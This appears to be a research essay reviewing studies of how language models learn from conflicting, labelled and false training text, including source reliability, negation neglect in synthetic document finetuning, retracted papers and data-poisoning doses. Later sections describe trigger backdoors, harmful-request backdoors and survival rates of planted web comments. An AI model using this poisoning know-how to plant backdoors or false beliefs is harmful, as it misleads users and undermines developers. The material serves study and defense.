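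The strength of the effect depended on how often each tag was right, and the effect vanished when each was right half of the time. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the tag influenced the model more than a particular definition's fit with the answers did. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found the effect in LLaMA 2, two other language models and a small image classifier. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters.

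Gradients, the directions in which training examples push the model's weights, may partly explain this effect. After the first stage, a new definition with the reliable tag pushed the weights in a direction more like that of the matching questions and answers than a definition with the other tag did, so learning the reliably tagged definition also improved the answers. It is unclear why training produces this alignment. Averaging gradients over more examples at a time weakened the effect, as one theory predicts, but it also made the model worse at the whole task.

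*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), a later paper, gives a more psychological reading, in which the model infers that a source is reliable because this would explain the rest of its training data. Two of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results fit this reading poorly. When they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen before the second stage, than on those with the reliable tag, and they could not explain why. The effect also appeared only when the name came last in the definition, which should make no difference to whether a source is reliable.

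### Is formal text simply easier to learn?

Formal text may win conflicts simply because the model stores its facts more firmly, regardless of how reliable the text is. When Li and colleagues trained LLaMA 2 on one style at a time, with no conflicting versions, the model learned facts faster from newspaper-style and scientific text than from the informal styles, and finished with higher accuracy. It also learned faster from well-spelled text.

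Several things could explain such a difference. Misspelled words split into unusual tokens, and a novel may put many extra words between a name and a date. Styles may also differ in how often the name comes before the fact. Models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and word order had a large effect in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment. Li and colleagues used 50 sentence patterns for each style but did not control whether the name or the fact came first.

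Ease of learning cannot explain everything. The novel-style text was just as hard to learn when the model came to favour it as when the model favoured newspapers, but other text now agreed with it more often. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags were random strings, so neither should have been easier to learn from. The training loss was almost identical for the two kinds of definition, yet the model made more use of one kind when it answered questions.

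So a model can learn to weigh sources by their record, at least in finetuning. Li and colleagues lacked the resources to test whether LLaMA 2 acquired its preference for newspapers this way during pretraining. The test would require training two models from scratch, one on a corpus where newspapers agree with most other text and one where novels do. It would take less compute to adjust the styles until a model learns from them equally fast, then test which one it favors when they conflict. I suspect that both a source's record and how easily the model learns from its style contribute, but the existing results don't show how much.

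### Truthful personas

A model could also group sources. A medical journal and a national newspaper cover different subjects, but they share a careful style and tend to be accurate. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, call such a cluster of writers a persona. They suggest that a model infers from the context which persona is writing and continues the text accordingly. It could then extend truthful behaviour to subjects it has never seen a particular source cover.

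The first test used Alpaca and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe trained on the model's activations while it processed the question predicted better than chance whether the answer would be true. The model had not yet produced any of the answer, so something about the question must have indicated whether it would be true.

Next they finetuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. The share of answers that an automated judge rated true rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia questions did not raise it. When the researchers rated the answers themselves, the share rose less, from 32% to 58%. On a separate set of misconceptions, it rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false premise,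 and "no" is often the right answer, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to contradict the question.

In a third experiment, Joshi and colleagues controlled the training text by training small transformers on equations by invented writers. Each operation symbol had a true meaning and a false one. For example, a symbol's true meaning might be addition, while some writers used it for subtraction. Writers A and B nearly always used the true meanings, and C nearly always used the false ones. Four more writers appeared in the training text with only three of the four operations, and the researchers tested how the model completed these writers' equations with the fourth.

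The model gave the true answer on the fourth operation for a writer who had been truthful about the first three, and the false answer for a writer who had been untruthful about them. Only A, B and C had used the fourth operation in the training text, and together they used its true meaning about 63% of the time. That overall share cannot explain opposite answers to the same kind of equation. When A, B and C were instead each truthful about a different pair of operations, so that no general truthful persona existed, the model showed no clear pattern.

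Probes found both the true and the false answer in the model's activations, regardless of which writer the equation named. The model seems to have computed both and then selected one to suit the writer. Real text is harder because it does not label every statement with its writer, and one answer may be easier to compute than the other.

The content of a text, as well as its style, may be a clue to a persona. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* reports an experiment on Llama 3 8B with statements about which languages people speak. After two false statements, the probability of the correct answer in the next one was less than a quarter of what it was after two true statements. The statements were all plain sentences of the same kind, so the model must have responded to their content.

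### One author, one vote

A model has no obvious basis for weighing authors differently if nothing marks some as more reliable. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, studied this case with 120 simulated societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some or all of 200 items, like a ranking of tennis players by height, and wrote texts in an artificial language that could only express which of two items ranked higher. All the authors in a society contributed equally to its corpus.

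Betz and Richardson trained a separate T5 model from scratch on each corpus. To measure a model's degree of belief in a comparison, they hid the word for "taller" or "shorter" and recorded the probability the model assigned to each. They compared these probabilities with the vote ratio, the share of authors who held that view, counting each author who expressed no view as half a vote.

When more than two thirds of the authors expressed a view, the model's probability typically differed from the vote ratio by 0.10 to 0.15. This is fairly close to frequency matching, though most models were somewhat overconfident, with probabilities nearer to 0 or 1 than the votes. When few authors expressed a view, the gap was much larger. In some of these cases, the model may have inferred an answer from related comparisons. For example, if a text puts Ann above Bea and Bea above Cat, Ann must be above Cat.

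A model that matches the votes on each sentence separately can contradict itself even if every author is consistent. Suppose three authors rank three players by height as follows.

| Author | Tallest | Middle | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ann | Bea | Cat |
| Second | Bea | Cat | Ann |
| Third | Cat | Ann | Bea |

Two of the three put Ann above Bea, two put Bea above Cat, and two put Cat above Ann. A model that matches the votes will give each of these statements a probability of 0.67, although they cannot all be true. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. Some of the trained models violated as many as one in five of the logical constraints that Betz and Richardson checked. Models tended to violate more constraints when the votes also violated more (a correlation of 0.54).

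Because every author wrote the same amount, the experiment cannot show whether models follow the number of authors who support a claim or the number of documents that do. Abreu and colleagues simulated writers who could write less about subjects they knew badly, and their results suggest that models follow the number of documents.

### Newer models and labelled sources

Recent tests of source preferences in newer models put the sources in the prompt, where they are much easier to vary than in training text. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, attached different outlets' names to news stories with the same content and asked 12 models to choose the better one. The larger models strongly preferred particular outlets, and their preferences were similar, perhaps because they had learned from similar web text. Preferences also depended on the subject.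 A medical journal won 96% of comparisons when the papers were about health, but 19% when they were about computer vision.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) removed the influence of style and familiar names by giving 13 models conflicting facts in identical tables, attributed to invented sources. Most models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, and then individuals and social media users. But when a social media user's table appeared twice, attributed to the same user both times, the models favoured it over a government table. Naming two users above a single table had much less effect, so the models responded more to repeated text than to the number of independent sources.

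Models' preferences for some sources over others do not make them reliable judges of sources. *The SMeL Test* (2025) put competing answers from more and less trustworthy sources in the prompt, and no model consistently followed the more trustworthy one. Llama models tended to favour whichever source came first, and GPT-4o often favoured the last.

Developers can also label sources during pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts a document's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses ordinary documents so that the finished model works without the labels. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score of a standard model trained on 100 billion. Labels for topic or quality gave no such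 gain. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that quality labels do help if they are detailed enough, but adding them to web addresses brought no further benefit.

Putting a web address before a text evidently helps a model predict and learn from it, as we would expect if sources differ in what they tend to assert. But these gains are in learning speed and general test scores. To find out whether addresses also change which claims a model adopts, researchers would have to train it on conflicting claims under different addresses, then see which claim it gives when the addresses are removed.

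## Does a sentence that denies a claim count against it?

The support ratio counts every page that denies a claim as a document against it. When Jia and colleagues counted text about vaccines and autism, a page debunking the link lowered the ratio, no matter how often it repeated the claim. Counting denials this way is correct only if a model learns from them that the claim is false. A network trained to predict words might instead learn the claim without learning that it was denied.

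Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Negation Neglect* by finetuning models on false stories with clear warnings attached. The models learned the stories as fact almost as readily as they would have without the warnings. When the denial was in the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", the models mostly learned the denial correctly.

### Six invented claims

The researchers made up six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook, and that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. Another claim was about the work of Brennan Holloway, a dentist who does not exist, so the models had no earlier knowledge of him.

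For each claim, the researchers generated about 10,000 documents of many kinds that treated it as true. In one, Reddit users argue over whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility. They then added several sentences before and after each document, warning that the story was false. One warning, quoted in *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026), reads "The scenario presented is wholly imaginary from beginning to end". In a stricter version, they also put a reminder immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim.

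Training on generated documents like these is called synthetic document finetuning. Mayne and colleagues finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B for each claim. They asked each copy 50 questions, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, and questions designed to show whether the model was only parroting the claim. The belief rate is the share of questions that a model answers as if the claim were true.

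| What the model received | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the claim | 2.5% |
| Finetuning on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Finetuning on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings in its prompt, no finetuning | 15.3% |

The warnings lowered the belief rate by less than four percentage points, and the extra reminders made little difference. The model could understand the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when it read the same documents in its prompt (last row). Mayne and colleagues found the effect in every model they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese model.

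Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had already found a weaker form of this effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They put a disclaimer at the top of each document, and in one version also listed which parts were false. This lowered the model's belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Yet when asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily identified them as false.

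The same model's belief also hardly changed when Slocum and colleagues replaced the invented experts and institutions in the documents with famous ones, or removed them. The source preferences described earlier therefore have limits. A model may learn to favour a source whose track record appears in its training text, but a respected name does not necessarily make a new claim more convincing.

Penman independently repeated the warning experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The Sheeran and dentist tests used documents from Mayne and colleagues, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The other two tests used new invented subjects and much shorter training. The table gives the share of answers that treated the false content as false.

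| Subject | Trained without warnings | Trained with warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran | 22% | 22% |
| The dentist | 30% | 0% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% |

The warnings did not consistently help. The 30% figure for the dentist has a margin of error of 20 percentage points, so it is not good evidence that warnings made matters worse.

### Where the denial stands

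Mayne and colleagues changed the documents in several ways to see what would prevent the false belief. Adding corrections that said what had really happened, for example that the American sprinter Noah Lyles won the race, reduced the average belief rate to 39.9%. Belief remained highest for the more plausible claims.

Other labels did no better than a plain warning. In Qwen3.5-35B, a smaller model, the average belief rate rose from 12.0% before finetuning to above 97% with each of four alternative labels, including one that called the story fiction and one that gave the claim a 3% probability of being true. A model that had learned the 3% label properly would have treated the claim as very unlikely.

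Denials inside the sentence worked far better. For two of the claims, the researchers generated new documents that naturally described the claim as a myth, with sentences like "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". The belief rate was 7% for the claim about the dentist and 0% for the other.

The 7% came from fill-in-the-blank questions, where the model often wrote "dentist" even though it denied in open answers that Holloway was one. Thousands of sentences saying that he was not a dentist had linked his name to the word. When Mayne and colleagues repeated the training without counting the loss on words related to dentistry, the belief rate fell to 1.6%. So even a denial that a model learns correctly can leave an association that looks like belief in some tests.

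Models show a similar tendency when they read negations in a prompt. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models pairs of unfinished sentences that differed only in a negation, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each pair, the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to two answers, one right for each sentence. The models preferred the right answer for 92% to 97% of the positive sentences, but only 45% to 58% of the negative ones. A typical mistake was naming a bird as an animal that cannot fly.

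In at least 95% of the pairs, adding "not" shifted the probabilities in the right direction, though often not far enough to change which answer ranked first. Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention in the later layers, which promotes words that commonly go with the subject whether or not the sentence is negative. Switching off this attention raised accuracy on negative sentences to between 64% and 69%. They traced this pattern to pretraining.

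Post-training can improve the use of negation. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on statements with and without negation. Probes on every model's activations could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but several base models answered badly when asked whether the statements were true. Post-training fixed this. Both studies put the negation in the prompt, so they don't show what a model learns from negated sentences in its training data.

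### Why a warning may fail to attach to its claim

The training loss suggests how a model can learn a claim without its warning. Suppose a document begins by warning that what follows is false, then continues "Sheeran won the gold medal". To predict "gold" better, the network can make the claim more probable only after a warning, or everywhere. Both changes fit such documents equally well, because these documents never show what should follow when there is no warning. The second change increases the loss only on other text, such as an ordinary report that Lyles won.

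A denial inside the sentence changes the words the model has to predict. After "Ed Sheeran did", the next word is "not", so training doesn't reward the model for continuing with the claim that he won. The correct denial is also the easiest to learn. With a separate warning, the model has to learn to treat the claim as conditional on text that may be hundreds of words away. The post *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* likewise describes the effect as incomplete learning of a conditional behaviour.

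This argument shows that two solutions are possible, but not why training favours one. Mayne and colleagues investigated why in a two-phase experiment. In the first phase, they trained Qwen3.5-35B on the documents with repeated warnings, such as those about the eruption of Vesuvius, and on answers to 150 open questions about the claim. The original model had written these answers, so they either denied the claim or did not mention it.

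After this phase, the model denied the claim and still predicted the documents well. Its average loss on new documents with warnings fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as without the extra answers. In the second phase, the researchers removed those answers and continued training on the documents alone. The belief rate rose quickly, especially for the more plausible claims.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that the networks have an inductive bias towards treating the claim as true, which means they favour that solution over others that fit the training text equally well. Training can find a solution that denies the claim, but further training moves the networks away from it. Mayne and colleagues do not explain where the bias comes from.

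The 150 answers trained the model to deny the claim when asked about it, but the model may still have stored the story as fact. In that case, the second phase removed only the habit of denying the claim, not a stored belief that the story was false. To find out whether this explains the result, researchers would have to test how the model uses the claim in tasks that the answers did not cover.

Penman's main experiment gives better evidence that a network can store a story together with its false status. It used Goggles, a small additional network that adjusts the gradients during finetuning. Penman trained Goggles to produce weight changes that would make a model answer like a copy told that the documents were fictional. A model then trained through Goggles on the Sheeran documents, without any warnings, treated the story as false in 94% of its answers; for the dentist, the figure was 76%.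 Goggles was active throughout this training, so the experiment does not show whether the model would have kept the story's false status under ordinary finetuning.

Telling a model to pretend that false claims were true reduced its belief in them more than warning it that they were false. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on chats instead of documents. They used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) to give the model the false facts, identify them as false and tell it to pretend that they were true. After this training, the model did not believe the claims when the system prompt was removed. The same kind of instruction at the top of an ordinary document reduced belief but did not fully prevent it.

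Slocum and colleagues suggest that the chat training changed how the model plays a role but not its usual truthful behaviour. However, the system prompt also contained the false facts, so training may have put less pressure on the model to store them. A small unpublished test by Mayne and colleagues supports the second explanation. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, excluded it from the loss, and trained the model to reply with an entire document about the claim. The model did not adopt the belief at all. It could predict much of the reply from the paragraph, so training put less pressure on it to change what it had stored about the world.

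The effect extends from claims to behaviour, though less consistently. Mayne and colleagues trained models on chats in which an assistant behaves harmfully, each with a warning that a model should not respond this way. Qwen3-30B adopted the harmful behaviour at a similar rate to a copy trained without the warnings, but not every model did.

### Would the same thing happen in pretraining?

One objection is that models identify Harry Potter as fiction, even though the novels tell their story as if it had happened and web pages retell it at length. If a model always learned the story but not that it was fiction, it should describe Hogwarts as a real place.

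Mayne and colleagues reply that the corpus contains much more than the story and a warning. Many documents consistently describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films, which gives the model true statements to learn. These statements resemble corrections and in-sentence denials more than separate warnings. Mayne and colleagues also suspect that post-training plays some part. Because these influences act together, the Harry Potter example cannot show which of them matters.

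They have also reported informally that when half of the documents supported a claim and half denied it within the sentence, the belief rate for the more implausible claims ended near 0%. A model that matched only the frequencies in this new text, where the support ratio was 0.5, would have given the claim a probability of about 0.5. But the model also had knowledge from pretraining, where many documents named the real winner of the race. The result is compatible with frequency matching over both sets of text, or with a model that gives extra weight to denials of claims it already gives a low probability. They gave the figure from memory, and a belief rate does not measure the underlying probabilities.

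Another informal observation suggests that a model can treat a story as fiction even without a warning in the documents. After finetuning on documents claiming that an earthquake destroyed San Francisco in 2023, Kimi K2.5 sometimes dismissed the event as the plot of the 2015 film *San Andreas*. Adding warnings to the documents never seemed to make this much more common. The researchers now think they trained the model too gently in these runs, so it may not have fully absorbed the story.

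Several features of the experiments, including the unfamiliar format, might make warnings weaker than they would be in pretraining. Web pages seldom tell a long false story and then deny it sentence after sentence. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a model learned to use a random tag because the tag had repeatedly predicted which definitions were correct. A model that has seen few documents in the warning format has had no such opportunity to learn. Mayne and colleagues consider this a likely explanation, but their small attempt to teach the format gave mixed or negative results.

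Some evidence suggests that models can learn labels for uncertainty if the labels appear throughout training. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on generated text in which written reasoning marks individual claims as confident or uncertain. When the reasoning of the 350-million-parameter model contained mostly uncertain markers, the factual precision of its output fell from 0.35 to 0.25. Two larger models showed the same pattern, but a 56-million-parameter model did not. These three models had evidently learned what the markers indicate about their own output. The experiment did not test whether they would disbelieve a claim that their training text labelled false.

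The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, might matter too. Pretraining also mixes each document with text on many other subjects. If a model learns to predict in every context that Sheeran won, its predictions get worse on ordinary reports of the race, which should push it to separate the two contexts. In Penman's experiment, mixing in an equal amount of general text was not enough to produce this separation. The added text would have to state the truth about the same subject, as the corrections did.

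Most of these studies also used low-rank finetuning. This method leaves a weight matrix W fixed and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. The rank, which is the width of the thin matrices, limits how complicated the change to the layer can be. A low rank could favour learning a claim without its warning, if learning both requires a more complicated change.

The rank does not seem to be the main cause, at least within the range researchers have tried. Mayne and colleagues found similar results for different ranks up to 64, the highest their training service allowed. Slocum and colleagues implanted beliefs even with rank 1, though it took ten passes over the documents. The outcome could still differ when all the weights can change freely. Pretraining a model from scratch on false stories about many subjects, each labelled as false and spread among billions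 of words of ordinary text, would settle the question.

### Retracted papers

The same thing may happen outside the laboratory with retracted scientific papers. Journals often leave a retracted paper online with a notice at the top. The paper still states its findings as fact, and the warning is separate, much as in the experiments. A model that learns little from the notice would probably repeat the findings.

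Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, took 61 claims from retracted papers that had received a lot of attention online, such as the claim that green coffee extract reduces obesity. They asked ChatGPT 4o-mini ten times whether each claim was true, and it answered yes or responded positively about two thirds of the time. They also asked it to assess the quality of 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised other concerns, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction.

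This fits negation neglect, but other explanations are at least as good. The model may have trained on copies made before the retraction, or on news stories that reported the original finding and were never updated. Some retractions came after its training data ended in October 2023. A retracted claim can also be true, because a journal may withdraw a paper for unreliable evidence even when other research supports its conclusion.

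*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three newer open models on 161 prominent papers retracted before October 2023. The retractions came at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so the data could have included them. Given a title and abstract, the models identified only 12% to 18% of the papers as retracted. They wrongly labelled only about 0.1% of valid papers as retracted, so they had learned something about the retractions. All three models identified the same 14 retracted papers, whereas fewer than one would be expected by chance.

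Many of the wrong answers stated that the title and abstract gave no sign of a retraction. The models may therefore have only checked the prompt for a notice, without using what they had learned in training. A different question might have revealed more knowledge.

In another test, chatbots may have associated retraction with a researcher more strongly than with particular papers. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes how Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. The list contained 50 retracted papers by the anaesthesia researcher Joachim Boldt, 50 of his valid papers, and others by people with the same surname and initial. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the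 papers by other people.

The most relevant evidence again comes from early, informal tests. Mayne and colleagues found cases where a model repeated the conclusion of a retracted paper when asked about the subject, but knew about the retraction when asked about the paper. Negation neglect predicts this combination because it means the model has stored both the claim and the warning without connecting them. They did not pursue the tests because copies without a retraction notice and later commentary made the cause hard to isolate. With a public corpus such as OLMo's, researchers could count the copies of each paper with and without a notice, and look for findings that appear almost only with one.

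### Counting a page that debunks a claim

A debunking page can support a claim, contradict it or do some of both, depending on its wording. The sentence "Magnets do not relieve arthritis" contains its own denial. A page that reproduces a seller's enthusiastic description of magnet therapy under the heading "False" more closely resembles the documents with separate warnings. Many fact-checks contain both kinds of sentence and also explain the evidence.

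Suppose a corpus has S documents that assert a claim, D that deny it within the sentence, and L that repeat it at length under a separate label. If a fraction v of the effect of each labelled document goes to support and the rest to contradiction, the effective support ratio is

R = (S + vL)/(S + D + L).

With 20 assertions, 30 in-sentence denials and 50 labelled documents, the usual count sets v to 0 and gives a ratio of 20%. The ratio rises to 45% if v is 0.5 and 70% if v is 1. When v is above 0.6, most of the effective text supports the claim even though most of the documents reject it.

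The belief rates in the finetuning experiments are not estimates of v, because the models were trained on large numbers of documents with the same message and can reach a high belief rate even if each document has only a modest effect. But the small gap between 88.6% and 92.4% suggests that v can be high for separate warnings, and the results for in-sentence denials justify counting those denials as contradicting text.

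In Dolma, the support ratio for the claim that vaccines cause autism would rise from 31% to 50% if 27% of the contradicting documents counted entirely as support. Jia and colleagues sorted the documents by their position on the claim, not by where the denial appeared, so their counts do not show how many contradicting documents count as support.

Neglect on this scale is probably either uncommon in pretraining or corrected by post-training, since the tested models mostly denied the medical claims when asked directly for evidence. To measure v for real text, researchers would have to sort the contradicting documents by wording and test whether base models support a claim more when its denials mostly appear in separate labels.

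## How much new text does it take to change an answer?

Sorting documents into those that support a claim and those that contradict it doesn't show how many it takes to change a model's answer. The number matters because new web pages appear every day, some written to mislead, and developers keep training existing models on newer text. Researchers have measured the effect by adding known numbers of false documents, from 250 in a corpus of 260 billion tokens to 40,000 in a finetuning set of 80,000 documents.

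### Three measures of a dose

The amount of text behind a claim can mean any of three quantities:

- The count is the number of supporting documents.
- The corpus share is the supporting text divided by all training text.
- The support ratio, as before, is the supporting share of the documents for or against the claim.

Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, 750 of which give the true date of a well-known battle. Somebody adds 250 documents with a false date for the battle and 250 with a false founding date for a village that no other document mentions. A second corpus from the same sources is 20 times larger, so 15,000 of its documents give the battle's true date.

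| Size of corpus | Count for each false date | Corpus share | Support ratio, village | Support ratio, battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million documents | 250 | 0.00025% | 100% | 25% |
| 2 billion documents | 250 | 0.0000125% | 100% | 1.6% |

If answers depend only on the count, a model trained on the large corpus should give both false dates as often as one trained on the small corpus. If answers depend on the corpus share, it should give both much less often. If answers depend on the support ratio, it should give only the battle's false date less often, and it would take 5,000 documents to bring that date's ratio back to 25%.

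### When 250 documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed as the training corpus grew. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each corpus. Each one began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only after the trigger), in this case writing gibberish.

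The measure of the attack's success was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is higher for gibberish than for fluent text. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant that the text had noticeably broken down. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, although those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

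The same pattern held when Souly and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Whether the attack worked depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The number of documents needed can stay constant here because no other text competes with them. The trigger appears nowhere else in the pretraining corpus, so the support ratio for "gibberish follows" is 100% however large the corpus becomes, as it was for the village. Training on ordinary documents also does little to undo the backdoor, because the model's predictions after the trigger hardly affect its loss on them. The ratio was 100% in the failed attack too, so a model evidently also needs a minimum number of encounters. It can retain some trace of a document well before that point. *From Training Exposure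 to Membership Evidence* (2026) found that such traces in OLMo 2 grew linearly with the number of copies, up to 32, though it measured memorisation rather than belief.

The claim that vaccines cause autism is widely discussed, so another 250 supporting documents in Dolma would raise its ratio of 31% by only about 0.1 percentage points. Reaching 50% would take 56,000 more supporting documents, or 560,000 in a corpus ten times larger with the same mix. If the ratio matters more than the count, as Jia and colleagues' medical data weakly suggest, Souly and colleagues' result does not apply to such claims.

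A model with limited capacity can fail to learn facts that make up too small a share of its training text, even if no other text contradicts them. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people with web text and trained a model with 70 million parameters. When biographies made up 20% of the text, the model learned almost none of the facts, even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to rise steadily only when the share passed 30%.

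Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. When biographies make up less than a certain share of the training text, a small model reduces its loss more by using its capacity for general patterns in web text than for the biographies. Larger models have room for both, so their threshold is lower. Removing some of the people at random also helped the model learn the rest, because each remaining biography then appeared more often. The biographies contained 1.6 million separate facts, whereas a backdoor is one simple rule, which is probably why 0.00016% of the text was enough for the backdoor while 20% was too little for the biographies.

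### Planting false facts

False claims about the real world are a harder test, because the model's training data usually contains text that contradicts them. Slocum and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 generated documents per claim, each about 500 tokens. The model typically began to answer as if a claim were true between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000, the rate of such answers was already high for the more plausible claims, while for claims that contradict basic knowledge it kept rising up to 40,000.

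With the same amount of training, 2,000 documents repeated 20 times worked about as well as 40,000 different ones for plausible claims, but for one very implausible claim, using the repeated documents lowered the belief rate from 80% to 50%. When Slocum and colleagues used more kinds of document while keeping the total at 40,000, the model's direct answers hardly changed, but it applied the claim more often in related tasks.

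These experiments mixed the false documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages. A developer who publishes models under the name siddharthmb used a much smaller share of false documents. The developer continued pretraining a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for two passes over about 160 million tokens. The mixture included 8,000 documents for the false claim that cakes should bake at 450°F and 8,000 for an invented theory about Antarctic geology. Together with some paraphrased mathematics questions, these documents made up 4.9% of the tokens. The belief rates for the two claims rose from 5% to 65% and 82.5%.

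The count of 8,000 is within the range where Slocum and colleagues saw belief emerge, though each claim's share of the corpus was about 20 times smaller than in their experiment. This suggests that the count matters more than the share, but the two experiments used different models and amounts of repetition. The other 95% of the tokens also provided mild competition at most, since they came from a general corpus, little of which would concern oven temperatures or Antarctic geology.

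Finetuning a model on one false claim can also change whether it treats related claims as true. An informal experiment finetuned Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on 40,000 to 80,000 documents per claim, and used a probe to score statements from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Related statements were ones that the false claim makes more likely. For example, the false claim that a planet has been discovered makes it more likely that schools have updated their science curricula.

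| False claim | Documents | Change in the claim's score, 3B / 8B | Change in related statements, 3B / 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 40,000 | +0.53 / +0.38 | +0.27 / −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet found in 2024 | 60,000 | +0.05 / +0.09 | +0.05 / −0.06 |
| Results in mathematics depend on location | 80,000 | +0.21 / +0.54 | +0.10 / +0.16 |

Every planted claim scored higher after training, but scores for related statements rose consistently only in the smaller model. The gains do not follow the number of documents, partly because the claim about the planet already scored 0.94 and 0.85 before training. The planet's discovery was invented, so these high scores also show that a probe's output is an imperfect measure of belief.

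Results for unrelated statements changed too. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average gap between plainly true and plainly false statements shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Finetuning on two sets of ordinary conversations left the gap almost unchanged, but finetuning on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75. So at least some of this reduction may come from training on an unusual kind of text, whether or not the text is false.

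### True and false text about the same fact

Unlike these experiments, *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) varied the support ratio. The study took 52 well-known facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, and continued training Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on text only about these facts. In each run, a fixed percentage of the text gave a plausible false answer, such as Marseille, and the rest gave the true one.

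| Share of the new text that was false | Answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Above 55%, at most about 64% |

Typically, another 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version. If that figure was 30% throughout, false answers made up about 10% of the remaining answers in the first row, 43% in the second and 80% to 90% in the third. These shares are fairly close to how often the false version appeared in the new text. But the models often switched abruptly from one answer to the other during training, so the averages could also come from a mixture of facts on which the models had switched completely and facts on which they had not switched at all.

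The result doesn't fit the idea that the models' answers match frequencies across all the text they were trained on. The original training text must have named Paris far more often than the new text named Marseille, so the overall ratio of Marseille to Paris would have stayed close to zero.

Medical misinformation again raises the question of what a "small" amount of text is being compared with. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. Even a small amount could produce models that endanger patients, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US government health agency AHRQ. NYU Langone reports that the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann, whose team did the research, attributes the danger to models' heavy reliance on unverified text.

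A tiny share of a corpus can be a large share of the text on a narrow medical subject. Dolma has only about 500 documents that support or oppose magnet therapy for arthritis, so adding another 500 in support would raise the supporting share from 66% to 83%.

### Planted comments

Somebody who wants to influence a future model must first get text into its corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often automated comments on public web pages would survive. They found comments on 3.4% of pages in a large web crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments remained after a program extracted the page's text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters used for OLMo 3's corpus. Multiplying the three gives

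0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

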